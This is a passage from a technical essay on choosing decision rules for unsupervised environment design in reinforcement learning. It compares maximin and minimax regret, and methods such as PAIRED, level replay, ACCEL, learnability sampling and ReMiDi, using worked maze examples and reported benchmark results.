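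Puppe and Schlag find column linearity unintuitive and, following Chernoff, replace it with the independence axiom. Suppose a coin decides whether the robot runs at all. If the coin lands heads, the robot runs as usual. If it lands tails, the designer receives 200 in a sealed room and 0 elsewhere, whatever policy she has installed. Since tails pays the same for every policy, she should make the same choice before the toss as after heads. Before the toss, the average payoffs are:

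| | Open | Maze | Sealed | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 50 | 10 | 97.5 | 10 | 30 |
| Search | 30 | 40 | 85 | 30 | 20 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Under maximin, she installs Search before the toss and wants to replace it with Stay as soon as the coin lands heads. Under minimax regret, she chooses Search both times, because the coin only halves every regret. This is why independence favours minimax regret over maximin, as Stoye found. Maximin satisfies only the weaker version that Gilboa and Schmeidler use, in which tails gives the same reward on every level. Insufficient reason also satisfies the full axiom, so independence does not help to choose between it and minimax regret.

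Column duplication does separate those two, and the maze generator of Dennis and colleagues shows why it matters. The generator places 50 blocks in turn, and placing one on an occupied tile has no effect, so many sequences of placements produce the same maze. One placement can be wasted in many ways, so a particular maze with 49 blocks results from 26.5 times as many sequences as a particular maze with 50. A uniform distribution over sequences therefore makes the first maze 26.5 times as likely, which is hard to defend as a judgment about mazes. A uniform distribution over finished layouts would remove this bias, but the designer would still have to decide which layouts differ in a way that matters.

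Violating row adjunction matters little if the comparison set already contains every policy the robot could carry out. Convexity is reasonable if the designer is equipping a thousand warehouses and can let each robot draw its policy at random, but less reasonable if she has only one robot.

This makes a fairly good case for minimax regret for a designer without probabilities, but the axioms are weaker when achievable returns differ greatly between levels. The problem that Puppe and Schlag found for maximin when payoffs do not overlap also affects minimax regret. The axioms single out either rule only if the best possible return on each level is strictly higher than the worst possible return on every other level. Impossible mazes fail this condition, because their best return is 0 and no maze has a worst return below 0. Symmetry then applies to too few cases, since the designer can't swap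 the returns of an impossible maze with those of a solvable one. If anything, this supports removing impossible mazes before training starts.

### Is environment design the same problem?

Dennis and colleagues base their argument on Theorem 6, which states that for almost any ranking of policies that respects total domination, some environment policy Λ reproduces that ranking. A ranking respects total domination if it places one policy above another whenever the first policy's worst return is higher than the second's best.

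The proof constructs Λ one policy at a time, from the bottom of the ranking upwards. Each score must lie within the policy's own range of returns, above all the scores assigned so far and below the highest return of every policy still to come. Take the ranking by largest regret, which puts Search first, Sprint second and Stay last:

1. Stay scores 0 on any distribution of levels.
2. Sprint needs a score above 0 and below 80, the highest return of Search. A mixture of 25 percent Open and 75 percent Maze gives it 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40.
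3. Search needs a score above 40, and Open alone gives it 60.

The construction would fail if a ranking placed a policy above one that totally dominates it, because no distribution could give the dominated policy the higher score.

The theorem as stated fails in a borderline case. If Flail earns 0 on Open and Maze and −10 on Sealed, Stay does not totally dominate it, because both can earn 0. But no Λ can rank Flail above Stay, because Flail never scores more than 0. The theorem holds if we also require that rankings never place one policy above another whose worst return equals the first policy's best. All the rules discussed here meet this requirement, so the gap matters little.

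A more serious problem is that the theorem permits rankings that violate strong domination, which even maximax satisfies. Search earns more on every level than the policy with returns of 50, 10 and −40, but Λ can rank that policy above Search by scoring it on Open, where it earns 50, and scoring Search on Sealed, where Search earns −30.

For minimax regret, Dennis and colleagues construct a specific Λ and prove in Theorem 9 that the policies with the highest score are exactly the minimax regret policies. Each policy that no other policy totally dominates gets a baseline distribution on which its average return is a common value C. Λ(π) then draws the level with the largest regret for π with probability c/v, and otherwise draws from the baseline. Here v is the return of π on that level minus C, and c is the negative of its largest regret, rescaled to make c/v a valid probability. The score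 of π is

(c/v)(C + v) + (1 − c/v)C = C + c,

so it rises as the largest regret falls. In the floor-plan example, C has to be 0 because Stay always earns 0. With c = (100 − largest regret)/10, one version of the construction gives:

| | Largest regret | c | Λ(π) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 60, on Maze | 4 | 36% Maze, 64% Sealed | 4 |
| Search | 40, on Open | 6 | 40% Open, 60% Sealed | 6 |
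| Stay | 100, on Open | 0 | Open | 0 |

Search correctly has the highest score, but an agent that trains on these distributions never settles on it. This is because Λ scores each policy on that policy's own levels, while learning compares all policies on the current policy's levels. While the agent plays Search, 40 percent of its levels are Open and 60 percent are Sealed. Search averages 6 on them and Sprint would average 37, so the agent learns Sprint. Its levels then change to 36 percent Maze and 64 percent Sealed, where Sprint averages 4 and Search would average 9.6, so the agent goes back to Search.

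The construction is also circular as a practical method. To compute Λ(π), the designer needs the largest regret of π and the level on which it occurs. If she could find these for every policy, she could pick the minimax regret policy without Λ. The guarantee for PAIRED relies instead on the equilibrium argument in Theorem 2, where the adversary looks for high-regret levels without computing these mixtures.

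So the two problems are the same only in that Λ can encode a decision rule once someone has worked out the choices it implies. For an actual training run, the information Λ needs matters more. Maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz rule need only the agent's own returns, which the system can estimate by letting the agent play, but minimax regret also needs a benchmark that the agent's own attempts do not provide.

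## Whether regret can be estimated well enough to train on

In a grid maze, the best possible return is easy to calculate. A path-finding program finds the shortest route to the goal, and some policy follows exactly that route, even if only by luck. If the route takes 50 steps and the time limit is 250, the best possible return is 1 − 0.9 × 50/250 = 0.82, so an agent that averages 0.30 there has a regret of 0.52. For a robot hand or a racing car, finding the best possible return would require training a separate agent close to perfection on every level the adversary considers. Practical methods estimate regret instead. The guarantees for minimax regret require its true value, so they apply to these methods only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

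### How PAIRED trains three networks

PAIRED uses the antagonist's return as the benchmark. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. The agent and the antagonist each play the maze several times.
3. The system subtracts the agent's average return from the antagonist's best return. The result is the estimated regret.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates all three networks, with the estimated regret as the adversary's reward.

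If the antagonist earns 0, 0.7 and 0.8 in three attempts and the agent earns 0, 0 and 0.6, the estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the agent's average, or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Dennis and colleagues found that using the antagonist's best attempt made the adversary's reward less noisy. They also found that agents learned to solve longer mazes when the agent and the antagonist were trained with the ordinary maze reward than with a reward based on regret. The researchers think the regret reward made learning harder because each agent's score depended on how well the other happened to play. The agents they tested on hand-designed mazes were nevertheless trained with the regret reward.

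The bonus for speed encourages the adversary to start with easy mazes. The antagonist earns more reward by crossing a simple maze quickly than by crossing a hard one slowly, so if the agent fails both, the adversary gains more from the simple one. Once the agent can solve simple mazes, that gain disappears and the adversary has to build harder ones.

The regret estimate depends on the antagonist. If both agents fail in a solvable maze, the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret may be close to 1. Dennis and colleagues worried that a single antagonist might stop improving, so they tried two alternatives. One compared the best agent in a population with the population's average, and the other let two agents swap roles, with the better one always acting as antagonist. Both beat domain randomization and maximin on the difficult mazes but did worse than the original version. Dennis and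 colleagues suspect that the adversary can't coordinate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing, and their equilibrium result relies on that coordination.

### Domain randomization catches up

The first comparison of the three rules, which Dennis and colleagues made in the hand-designed mazes Labyrinth and Maze (50 trials per method in each), favoured PAIRED. Two years later, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, reported results for the same two mazes and ten others:

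| | Labyrinth, 2020 | Maze, 2020 | Labyrinth, 2022 | Maze, 2022 | Average of 12 mazes, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% | 45% | 43% | 62% |
| Adversary that lowers returns | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% | 45% | 2% | 39% |

Domain randomization went from last place to first. The adversary that lowers returns did badly both times, so that part of the original result was replicated.

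Nobody has isolated the reason for the change. In the later experiments, domain randomization varied the number of blocks between 0 and 60, so agents practised in both sparse and crowded rooms. Chance may also have contributed. The later figures for domain randomization in Labyrinth and Maze have standard errors of 23 percentage points over five training runs, which is only possible if some runs succeeded nearly every time and others almost never. Parker-Holder and colleagues also didn't retrain the two adversarial methods, but took those figures from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), where training ran for about 250 million steps.

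The 2020 comparison also wasn't a pure test of training under ignorance, because Dennis and colleagues chose their learning algorithms' settings partly by testing agents in a different labyrinth and a different maze. This was reasonable, and they did it for both PAIRED and the maximin adversary, but a designer who knows nothing about the conditions of use has no such levels to tune on.

PAIRED has also lost to domain randomization on other tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained agents to steer a simulated racing car from camera images and tested them on copies of 20 Formula One circuits. The adversary draws each training track by choosing up to 12 control points for a smooth curve. PAIRED's adversary found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist's way of driving. The agent then learned habits that worked badly even on simple tracks, and the tracks became simpler as training went on. Parker-Holder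 and colleagues trained a two-legged walker on rough terrain. Across six test terrains, domain randomization averaged a return of 61, PAIRED averaged −3 and the adversary that lowers returns averaged −6.

The racing result shows the risk of using a second agent as the benchmark. The difference between the two agents' returns approximates regret only if the antagonist is nearly the best possible driver on that track. When both agents are mediocre, the adversary can score well by finding tracks where their mistakes differ.

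### Comparing results with predictions

The alternative is to estimate regret from the agent's own experience. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a *value function* V, which predicts from an observation o how much reward the agent will still collect. The prediction error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at that step. It is positive if the step turned out better than V predicted. Jiang and colleagues describe two estimates of regret that use these predictions. For an episode of T steps, they are

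positive value loss = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 )

maximum Monte Carlo = (1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(oₜ) )

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later errors receive. R_max is the highest return the agent has obtained on that level so far.

If γ and λ are both 1, most terms in the first formula's inner sum cancel, leaving the reward the agent collected from step t onwards minus the reward V had predicted. Positive value loss averages these differences over the episode, counting negative ones as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo replaces the reward from this episode with the agent's best result on the level.

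Suppose that an episode lasts three steps and that reaching the goal pays 1. The table shows one episode on each of three solvable levels:

| | Success rate | True regret | Predictions V | This episode | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered level | 100% | 0 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | Success | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Borderline level | 50% | 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | Failure | 0 | 0.5 |
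| Unsolved level | 0% | 1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Failure | 0 | −0.2 |

On the mastered level, for example, the results beat the predictions by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which averages 0.3. (If the agent had succeeded on the borderline level with the same predictions, the positive value loss there would have been 0.5.)

The unsolved level has the highest regret, but neither estimate reflects this. The agent has never earned any reward there, so nothing in its experience distinguishes the level from one where the goal is out of reach. The mastered level has a positive score because the predictions were too low. This can easily happen when an agent sees only a small patch of the maze, because it can't tell at the start whether the maze is easy.

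Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that positive value loss is highly biased, because the agent's current policy may be a poor guide to what is achievable. Maximum Monte Carlo is meant to reduce the bias by using the agent's best result so far, but that result can also fall well short of what the best policy would get.

### Replaying the levels with the highest scores

With an estimate of this kind, a system needs neither an antagonist nor a neural network that designs levels. It can generate levels at random and keep the ones with high scores. *Prioritized level replay* does this with a buffer, a stored list of levels of fixed size. Jiang and colleagues propose a *robust* version, which repeats the following steps:

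1. Decide at random whether to try a new level or replay an old one.
2. To try a new level, generate one at random and let the agent play it, but do not update the policy.
3. To replay a level, draw one from the buffer, let the agent play it and update the policy.
4. In either case, compute the level's score and keep the level if its score is high enough for the buffer.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) explains that the system draws levels from the buffer by combining two weights for each level, one based on its estimated regret and the other on the age of that estimate. The age matters because practice on one level can change the agent's performance on others, so an old estimate may no longer be right.

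The unusual part is step 2, in which the agent plays a level and learns nothing from it. The original version of level replay did update the policy there. Jiang and colleagues justify the change with a game in which the agent faces two teachers. One picks levels with the highest regret and supplies a share q of the training episodes, while the other picks levels at random and supplies the rest. If the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns is W, then at equilibrium the agent's largest regret is within

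2W(1 − q)

of the lowest achievable value. With returns between 0 and 1 and half the episodes coming from each teacher, the bound is 1. This is no guarantee at all, because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. To get within 0.1, the agent would have to take 95 percent of its training from the first teacher. If it learns only from replayed levels, q is 1 and the gap vanishes.

This argument assumes that the first teacher always finds the level with the highest true regret. An actual buffer contains only randomly generated levels, ranked by an imperfect score. Random layouts almost never contain even one long wall. A buffer can keep the few that do and replay them many times, but it can't combine them into a proper maze.

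The method works well in practice despite this. In the maze experiments of Jiang and colleagues, agents trained with robust level replay solved significantly more test mazes than agents trained with domain randomization or the original version of replay, after the same number of policy updates. Well before 250 million steps, both versions of replay did better than PAIRED did after 3 billion. The agents learned to roughly follow the wall on their right, a sensible way to explore a maze they can't see all of. On the Formula One tracks, the robust version beat the original even though it updated the policy half as often. Jiang and colleagues also combined replay with PAIRED's adversary, which improved PAIRED's results considerably on the racing task, but not enough to match domain randomization.

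### Editing levels that have worked before

Parker-Holder and colleagues address the dependence on random generation with ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which adds one step to robust level replay. After the agent practises on a level from the buffer, ACCEL makes a few random changes to the level, such as adding or removing blocks. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and the level enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough. Training can start with empty rooms because the edits accumulate. After dozens of edits, an empty room may become a maze that uniform sampling would almost never produce.

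Editing helps only if similar levels have similar regret, which Parker-Holder and colleagues acknowledge as a key assumption. This is often true, but adding a single block to the only gap in a wall turns a difficult maze into an impossible one. ACCEL can tolerate such edits because it scores each edited level before the agent trains on it.

In the comparison where domain randomization solved 62 percent of trials across 12 mazes, robust level replay solved 71 percent and ACCEL solved 90 percent. When ACCEL started from randomly generated mazes instead of empty rooms, it still solved 88 percent. Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested the agents in much larger mazes than any they had trained on:

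| | 51 × 51 tiles | 101 × 101 tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Robust level replay | 25% | 4% |
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 53% | 8% |

To test whether the edits themselves were responsible, Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced them with an equal number of new random levels. After 10,000 policy updates, average success in the test mazes was 79 percent with edits and 58 percent without. On the walking task, ACCEL averaged a return of 203 when it started from easy terrain and 141 when it started from random terrain, compared with 103 for robust level replay. So part of ACCEL's advantage on this task came from a designer's knowledge of what an easy level looks like, which has little to do with regret.

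ACCEL can also fill its buffer with closely related levels. In a task with pools of lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a small buffer that received only edited levels with a larger one that also received new random levels. More of the high-scoring levels in the small buffer descended from a few ancestors, and the agent trained on it did worse in tests. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) criticizes both level replay and ACCEL more broadly for relying on random generation, and ACCEL for also making random edits. It returns to PAIRED's learned adversary and tries to make it more stable.

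### What the scores actually select

None of these results shows that the scores measure regret. A score could help just by discarding levels the agent learns nothing from. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examines which levels the scores select, and its findings are hard to reconcile with the theory.

Rutherford and colleagues used JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot has to reach a goal without hitting anything. The robot senses nearby obstacles with a laser scanner and controls its speed and rotation continuously. They took their best agent trained by level replay and collected 2,500 random levels, 250 in each of ten bands of the agent's success rate, from almost never solved to almost always solved. Then they computed both estimates of regret for every level.

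On a solvable level where the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the regret of an agent with success rate p is 1 − p, so a good estimate should fall as the success rate rises. Maximum Monte Carlo instead rose slightly with it. Positive value loss was weakly related to how much the agent could still learn from a level, but it varied so much that many mastered levels also got high scores.

The contents of the buffers are stronger evidence, because they show what the agents actually trained on. Rutherford and colleagues averaged these figures over the whole of training:

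| Source of levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Level replay, positive value loss | 85% | 96% |
| Level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 95% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 100% |

In these runs, the agents trained mostly on levels they had already mastered. An adversary that maximised regret would not fill its buffer with levels the agent solves 97 percent of the time while harder solvable levels were available.

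The formulas may not be at fault, since both scores would be fairly sensible if the value predictions were accurate. If V correctly predicts a chance p of success at the start of an episode, a success beats the prediction by 1 − p. This happens with probability p, so the positive value loss at that step averages p(1 − p). If the agent has solved the level at least once, maximum Monte Carlo at the same step is 1 − p, which is the true regret. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the predictions are the problem, because an agent with a narrow view of its surroundings can't tell how hard the level ahead is.

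The correlations come from one agent in one environment, and the abstract of *No Regrets* states them more strongly than the analysis does. Predictions may be better in tasks where the agent sees more. Even so, anyone who claims that a method trains on high-regret levels should check which levels are in its buffer.

### Choosing levels the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues propose to measure the agent's success rate, p, directly. They call p(1 − p) the *learnability* of a level, following earlier work by Georgios Tzannetos and coauthors. It is 0 for a level the agent always or never solves, 0.09 at a success rate of 90 percent, and 0.25, its maximum, at 50 percent. The factor p is the chance that the agent gets a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much room for improvement remains.

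A simple model leads to the same formula. Suppose the chance of success p depends on a skill s through the logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so a small increase in skill raises the success rate most where the agent currently succeeds half the time.

Their method, Sampling for Learnability, works as follows:

1. Generate several thousand random levels and let the current agent play each of them repeatedly, without updating the policy.
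2. Calculate p(1 − p) for each level and keep those with the highest values.
3. Train for a while on these levels, possibly mixed with new random ones, then start again.

On JaxNav, the levels selected this way had a mean success rate of 59 percent and a mean learnability of 0.22, compared with a mean learnability of 0.01 or 0.02 for level replay and ACCEL. The extra play in step 1 takes little time on modern hardware because thousands of simulations run in parallel and the network doesn't have to learn from them. A training run for a single robot took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for domain randomization, 84 for robust level replay and 98 for the robust version of ACCEL.

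PAIRED can behave much the same way. Suppose that the agent and the antagonist each solve a level with probability p, and that the antagonist plays it twice. The antagonist's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − p)², and subtracting the agent's success rate p leaves p(1 − p). Ignoring the bonus for speed, PAIRED's estimated regret is then, on average, the learnability of the level. Some of PAIRED's early success may therefore have come from selecting levels that its agents could sometimes solve.

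When chance affects the outcome, learnability can be high on a level where no policy can improve. If wheels slip at random and even the best policy reaches the goal only half the time, that policy has a regret of 0, but the level's learnability stays at its maximum of 0.25, so the system would keep choosing the level. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic tasks that end in either success or failure, and suggest the variance of the returns as a possible substitute for other tasks, but that would have the same problem when wheels slip at random.

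### Tests on each agent's worst levels

Hand-designed mazes are a small and arbitrary sample, and they don't test whether the agent does acceptably on its worst solvable level, which is the central promise of these methods. Rutherford and colleagues therefore developed a test that looks for those levels. They generate 10,000 random solvable levels, let the agent play each one ten times, and then have it replay the α percent on which it did worst. The score is its average success rate in the second round. Using the first-round results would make the score too low, because some levels land in the worst group through bad luck.

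Learnability gave the best results among the practical methods on single-robot JaxNav across a wide range of values of α. When α was 100, which makes the score the average over all levels, all methods, including domain randomization, did about equally well. On the grid mazes, most methods performed similarly on hand-designed levels, but learnability was clearly better on the worst random ones. When Rutherford and colleagues halved the maximum number of blocks in these mazes, the differences almost disappeared.

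In JaxNav with four robots, none of the established regret-based methods outperformed domain randomization, although learnability did. One reason may be that Rutherford and colleagues tuned the learning algorithm for domain randomization and then used the same settings for every method. This gives domain randomization a small advantage, but they also searched extensively for good settings of level replay and ACCEL, so the comparison seems fair overall. Much of the reported benefit of regret-based training may depend on how carefully researchers tune the baseline.

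Their results do not count against regret itself. In one experiment on single-robot JaxNav, they generated only solvable levels and ranked them by 1 − p, which is close to the true regret. This was the only method that matched learnability on both the worst levels and hand-designed ones. The same score performed poorly when they did not exclude unsolvable levels, because every unsolvable level has a success rate of 0 and gets the top score, so the method favours impossible levels just as a maximin adversary does.

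They also used learnability as the score in level replay and ACCEL, where it worked better than maximum Monte Carlo. This supports their claim that the main weakness was the score, rather than the buffer or the edits. The exact shape of the curve matters less than one might expect. Giving the same score to all levels with at least one success and one failure worked less well than p(1 − p), but it still beat every established regret-based method on JaxNav. A score closer to true regret, but with 0 for levels with no successes, did about as well as p(1 − p) on JaxNav and worse on a set of more varied grid tasks.

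### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Even with perfect regret estimates, the guarantees for PAIRED, robust level replay and ACCEL would hold only at an equilibrium, and Jiang and colleagues state that nothing in their theory ensures that training reaches one. The agent could still cycle between Sprint and Search indefinitely.

A buffer probably helps with this, because it keeps both Open and Maze in training. Jiang and colleagues compare it to a game-playing technique in which a program practises against old versions of its opponent as well as the latest one. But the classical results behind that technique concern the average of each player's past strategies, and the designer normally installs only the latest version of the agent.

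*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette et al., 2025) reformulates the adversary's task so that it has a single best distribution over levels for any given agent, and proves that the training algorithm converges when the agent and the adversary have exactly opposed aims. The agent's side is harder because a neural network can get stuck in many places. Convergence here means reaching a point where small adjustments no longer help, which may still be far from a minimax regret policy.

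Other researchers are still trying to improve the estimate. TRACED, a 2025 method, adds a second term to the usual score: the error of a model that predicts what will happen next in the environment. It also favours levels where practice seems to help on other levels. This gives the system more information about what the agent has yet to learn, but prediction error is not the shortfall from the best possible return either. Older methods also remain in use, for instance in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses robust level replay and ACCEL to train for minimax regret.

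### Learnability and the three rules

A designer who selects levels by learnability instead of regret is no longer following any of the three rules. Learnability can be treated as an environment policy Λ, which assigns to each policy the level where p(1 − p) is highest. Most policies solve some level about half the time, and Λ scores them on that level, so they all get about 0.5. A nearly perfect policy that still fails one difficult maze half the time would rank no higher than a poor policy that solves one maze half the time and fails everywhere else, and no one would choose a policy this way.

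Learnability also gives no reason to leave a bad stopping point. Suppose that an agent always reaches the goal on Open and never reaches it on Maze or Sealed. Its learnability is 0 on all three levels, so the method has no preference among them. Insufficient reason would train on all three equally. Minimax regret would select Maze, where the agent falls furthest short of what is possible. (In practice, the agent may still improve on Maze if there are intermediate levels, because what it learns on those can carry over.)

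It makes more sense to treat learnability as a way to speed up training, which still leaves the designer to choose the training objective. Tzannetos and coauthors, who derived the formula, wanted to raise average performance over a fixed pool of tasks with equal weights, which is the objective given by the principle of insufficient reason. They showed that in two simple settings, picking the task with the highest learnability at each step gives the largest expected improvement. The designer can pursue the same objective more directly by mixing in random levels, as Rutherford and colleagues did for half the training levels in the grid mazes.

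If every level is solvable and success gives a reward of 1, the levels with the lowest success rates also have the highest regret. As α shrinks towards a single level, the test on the worst α percent of levels therefore approaches the quantity that minimax regret minimises, at least for the sampled levels. With α at 100 percent, the test measures what insufficient reason maximises. Agents trained for learnability did well across this range, so the method can serve either rule in practice, although nothing guarantees that it will. Because the sample came from a random generator, the test can't show how the agents would do on structures that such a generator rarely produces.

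The designer's choice of method should probably depend on whether she can recognise an impossible level. If she can, for example by running a path-finding program on a maze, she can exclude impossible levels and rank the rest by 1 − p, which keeps in training the solvable levels that the agent always fails. If she can't, a level with no successes might be like Sealed or like Maze, and ranking by learnability excludes it either way. This avoids wasting practice on Sealed, but the robot may reach the warehouse without having practised on the floor plan where it had most to learn.

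## What to do when no policy can do well on every level

Even perfect measurements of regret can mislead training when levels look alike but require different actions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes. The agent walks along a corridor to a junction. The goal is to the left in one maze and to the right in the other, but the agent can't see it, so the mazes look identical. Turning towards the goal earns 1, and turning away earns −1.

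An agent that knew which maze it was in would earn 1 every time. An agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 in the first maze and 2 in the second. An agent that tosses a coin averages 0 in both, so its regret is 1 in both, and no policy has a lower maximum regret. This regret is *irreducible*, meaning that no single policy can remove it, because the two mazes look the same but call for different behaviour.

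Suppose the level space also contains ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. An agent that fails all of them has a regret of at most 0.9 on them. Minimax regret therefore ranks two coin-tossing agents equally even if one solves every ordinary maze and the other solves none. Training makes the problem worse, because an adversary that maximises regret ends up offering each T-maze half the time and never offers ordinary mazes. The agent then practises only on levels where it has nothing left to learn.

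This doesn't contradict the theorem by Dennis and colleagues about success on every solvable level, because it assumes that some policy can succeed on all of them. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still trains for plain minimax regret and repeats the guarantee along with its conditions, which a level space with T-mazes doesn't meet.

### Why a better score does not help

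*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* splits an agent's average regret on a distribution of levels into two parts:

average regret = (best average return of any single policy − this policy's average return) + irreducible regret

When the two T-mazes are equally common, every policy that turns at the junction averages 0, so the first part is 0 and the whole regret of 1 is irreducible. In the floor-plan example, with 60 percent Open and 40 percent Maze, the remaining 24 points of regret were also irreducible, at least for an agent limited to Sprint, Search and Stay.

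How much of the regret is irreducible depends on the mix of levels. If the adversary offered only the left-hand T-maze, the best policy would turn left and none of the regret would be irreducible. A score based on the agent's current results on one level therefore can't detect irreducible regret. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* lists the work of Beukman and colleagues among the reasons researchers have looked for new scores, but learnability, the leading alternative, does no better here. A coin-tossing agent succeeds half the time in each T-maze, so the learnability score, p(1 − p), takes its highest possible value of 0.25.

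A record of past attempts would be more informative. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, arrange levels in sequences from easier to harder and move to the next level when the agent's average return passes a threshold. In the first phase of their method, they abandon a sequence if the agent has practised on a level a set number of times without reaching the threshold. This would remove T-mazes, but also ordinary mazes that the agent is merely slow to learn.

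### Improving the policy where it can still change

Beukman and colleagues change the objective instead. Their rule, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, selects among the policies that minimax regret leaves tied:

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax regret game.
2. Set aside the levels that the adversary uses in it. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise when it plays those levels, where a situation means everything the agent has observed and done so far.
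3. Let a new adversary choose among the remaining levels. The agent may change its behaviour in all other situations to lower its largest regret on those levels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the adversaries have used every level.

Step 3 is the *refined game*. By Theorem 4.3, an agent in equilibrium in this game keeps its old regret on the levels set aside, and its largest regret on the other levels does not rise. Its regret on the levels set aside stays the same because it behaves exactly as before there. On the other levels, it could always keep its old policy, so it has no reason to accept a worse result. Theorem 4.4 extends this to any number of rounds. The policy after each round still satisfies minimax regret, and later rounds never undo earlier results. Neither theorem guarantees that a round will lower any regret.

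A small test problem shows how much freedom ordinary minimax regret leaves. The agent sees one of three signals and picks action A or B, and each signal is compatible with two levels. For one signal, the two levels work like the T-mazes and leave an irreducible regret of 1. For another, B is better by 0.2 on one level and A is better by 1.4 on the other. The agent does best there by picking A with probability 7/8, which gives a regret of 0.175 on both levels. The refined rule requires this choice, but ordinary minimax regret allows any probability of A from 2/7 upwards, because the regret then never exceeds 1. In the experiment, training for ordinary minimax regret quickly minimised the largest regret overall but left avoidable regret on the other levels, while training for the refined rule removed it.

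Beukman and colleagues show that applying minimax regret afresh in every situation, though it may seem simpler, can increase the agent's overall regret. In their example, an agent has to bet $100 on whether it is in level A or level B, after seeing a signal that is right 99 percent of the time. Following the signal earns $98 on average on either level, so its regret is 2. But both levels are still possible after the signal, and a bet on the wrong one has a regret of 200. Minimax regret applied at that point doesn't take into account how unlikely the error is, so the agent tosses a coin, and its regret measured from the start rises from 2 to 100. The refined rule avoids this by keeping the agent's behavior unchanged in any situation that earlier rounds have already covered.

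Another way to break ties, which can be stricter than the refined rule, is to compare the second-highest regrets, then the third-highest and so on. Imagine a third T-maze that looks the same as the other two but has ice at the junction. There the agent loses 0.5 if it runs and nothing if it walks, whichever way it turns. In the other two mazes, it makes no difference whether the agent runs or walks. If the agent happens to be running in the first round, the refined rule could lock in that behaviour at the junction and would then never correct it. Comparing the remaining regrets would select walking. Beukman and colleagues name this stricter rule as a goal for future work. Its drawback is that, like leximin, it can change its choice when the designer counts a level twice.

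Maximin also leaves ties. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) breaks some of them by keeping only the actions that lead to the best worst-case return, then searching among policies that use only these actions for the best one under the most favourable transition function. If exactly one policy remains, it is the one to use.

### ReMiDi and its tests

Beukman and colleagues built *ReMiDi* (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) on robust level replay to approximate the refined rule. ReMiDi fills one buffer with high-regret levels, trains on it for a fixed number of iterations, then starts another. It excludes a level from the new buffer if the agent's whole episode would look the same as on a level in an earlier buffer. It updates the policy on the remaining levels only from the point where the episode starts to look different. The full procedure could need as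 many rounds as there are levels, but the experiments used two or four buffers.

The clearest test is a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. On half of the randomly generated levels, the agent can see which lever is correct, and pulling it earns 1 while any other lever earns −1. On the rest, the answer is hidden and the rewards are 10 and −10. An agent that guesses on the hidden levels averages

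(1/64) × 10 − (63/64) × 10 ≈ −9.7,

compared with 10 for an agent that knows the answer, so its irreducible regret is about 19.7. On the visible levels, even an agent that always pulls a wrong lever has a regret of only 2. As expected, level replay trained almost entirely on hidden levels. Both methods found the hidden lever about once in 64 attempts, which is the best anyone can do. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agent always pulled the correct lever, while the agent trained by level replay was still more or less guessing. Both agents satisfy minimax regret.

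Without the tenfold rewards, guessing on both kinds of level would still satisfy minimax regret. But the agent's regret would be no higher on hidden levels than on visible ones it fails, so an adversary would probably have it practise on both.

The second large test used four simulated robots in Brax, a physics simulator. On some levels, the robot had to walk forward while the level distorted its movements. On the others, it had to guess whether one component of its action should be positive or negative, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The guess has an irreducible regret of 10,000, far more than a robot could lose by walking badly. These are the average returns for walking without distortion, over ten training runs:

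| | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level replay | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Adversary that lowers returns | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

In a maze experiment with T-mazes mixed in, level replay again trained almost exclusively on the T-mazes, and its agents did poorly in ordinary test mazes. Another experiment let the adversary blindfold the agent. Level replay then trained its agents mostly on blindfolded levels, but they still solved many test mazes, although fewer than ReMiDi's agents did. So agents can still learn to solve many levels when irreducible regret wastes most of their training.

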